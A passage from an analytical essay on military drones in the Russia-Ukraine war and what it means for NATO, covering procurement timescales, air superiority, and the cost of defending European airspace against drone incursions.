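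Air superiority would not end the drone threat either. NATO had undisputed control of the air over Poland in September 2025, and drones still got in. At the front, FPV crews can launch from basements a few kilometres away, and aircraft would find few of them. NATO soldiers would therefore need their own protection against small drones, however well its air forces performed.

### Whether Ukraine had a choice

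Shortages of artillery ammunition and air defence gave Ukraine strong reasons to use drones, which it could make at home, even if it would have preferred other weapons. Dominique Arel, a specialist on Ukraine at the University of Ottawa, told the same Canadian hearing that all NATO members together could not match Russia's yearly production of artillery ammunition. He said Russia's advantage in artillery had once been ten to one and had since fallen to perhaps five to one. He also estimated that Ukraine needed 25 Patriot-type air defence systems, although its allies had promised only seven and delivered fewer.

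Russia's behaviour is good evidence that drones are worth having even for an army with plenty of shells. Russia had far more artillery than Ukraine, but it still planned to increase drone production tenfold. It also used drones for work that artillery does badly, such as following a single moving vehicle and hitting it behind cover.

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has had air superiority, so the war does not show how an army that had it would use drones. Russia could not fly its aircraft freely over Ukraine, and some of its drones carry out attacks that crewed aircraft would otherwise have made. With air superiority, NATO might need fewer drones for such attacks. It would still need them to watch the next tree line or hit a single trench, because fighter aircraft are too expensive and scarce to send after every small target.

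Fried also cautions that aerial drones may not remain a decisive weapon in the longer term, because countermeasures are developing so quickly. This is a good reason to keep artillery, which jamming cannot stop, but a weaker reason to delay buying drones, because an army that does not use them will struggle to learn how to stop them.

### Buying drones in peacetime

If a drone design stays useful for only weeks, a large stockpile may be obsolete before a war begins. Ukraine avoids this problem by using its drones almost as soon as it makes them. NATO countries cannot do this in peacetime, and their purchases usually take years.

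Ukraine used about 200,000 FPV drones a month in 2025. At $500 each, that many would cost $100 million. A group of European countries could afford to buy this number every year, use the old ones for training and replace them with a newer design. This would give soldiers the practice that Pettyjohn says they need and keep factories working. It would not reproduce the pressure of a real enemy, so the LSE study's proposal to pay for Ukrainian expertise is more useful than just ordering Ukrainian models.

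Equipment that changes more slowly faces longer delays. The Baltic states need more radars that can detect drones, but bottlenecks in Europe's defence industry may delay deliveries, according to Euronews' *The Baltics need more drone radars, but European bottlenecks loom* (2026). The curve of the earth and the terrain can hide small, low-flying drones from distant radars, so each country needs many sensors close together. Stephen Saideman, another witness at the Canadian hearing, described a queue for portable anti-aircraft missiles, which every allied army now wants.

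Governments have to buy different kinds of equipment on different timescales. They can order radars and missiles years ahead because these stay useful for a long time. For small drones, it makes more sense to pay a manufacturer to keep production lines open and update the radio and software than to contract for a fixed design.

### Paying for air defence

Zvenyhorodskyi warns that Russia could use drones against Europe on a much larger scale once the war in Ukraine pauses. The 19 incursions into Poland amounted to about half the number of Shaheds Russia has launched at Ukraine on an average day.

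If Russia sent 40 drones a day at European countries for a year, the total would be 14,600. At the missile price and hit rate assumed earlier, destroying them all would take about 18,000 missiles and cost $18 billion. That is roughly 5% of the €343 billion that European Union countries spent on defence in 2024, according to the European Defence Agency. Europe could afford this but could not get enough missiles, because manufacturers make far too few and air forces would also need them against Russian aircraft and cruise missiles. Interceptor drones, also on the earlier assumptions, would destroy the same number of drones for about $146 million, provided there were crews close enough to every route.

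In the meantime, NATO needs something that can cover longer distances. RUSI proposes a multinational squadron of armed jet trainers, such as the Czech L-39NG with a targeting pod and rockets. Trainers cost much less to fly than an F-35 and are fast enough to catch a propeller-driven drone, and using rockets would save scarce air-to-air missiles. But the trainers would be very vulnerable to Russian air defences, so they suit peacetime incursions better than a war over the Baltic states. They would also be no help against FPV drones.

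The need was still urgent a year after the incursion into Poland. Bronk (2026) wrote in *NATO Needs a Drone-Interceptor Squadron* that NATO members were on alert for Russian drones almost daily. In May 2026, the alliance again used a fighter to destroy a single drone, this time over Estonia. The European Commission's defence roadmap of October 2025 set targets for the European Drone Defence Initiative, a network of sensors and counter-drone weapons, to be partly working by the end of 2026 and complete by the end of 2027.
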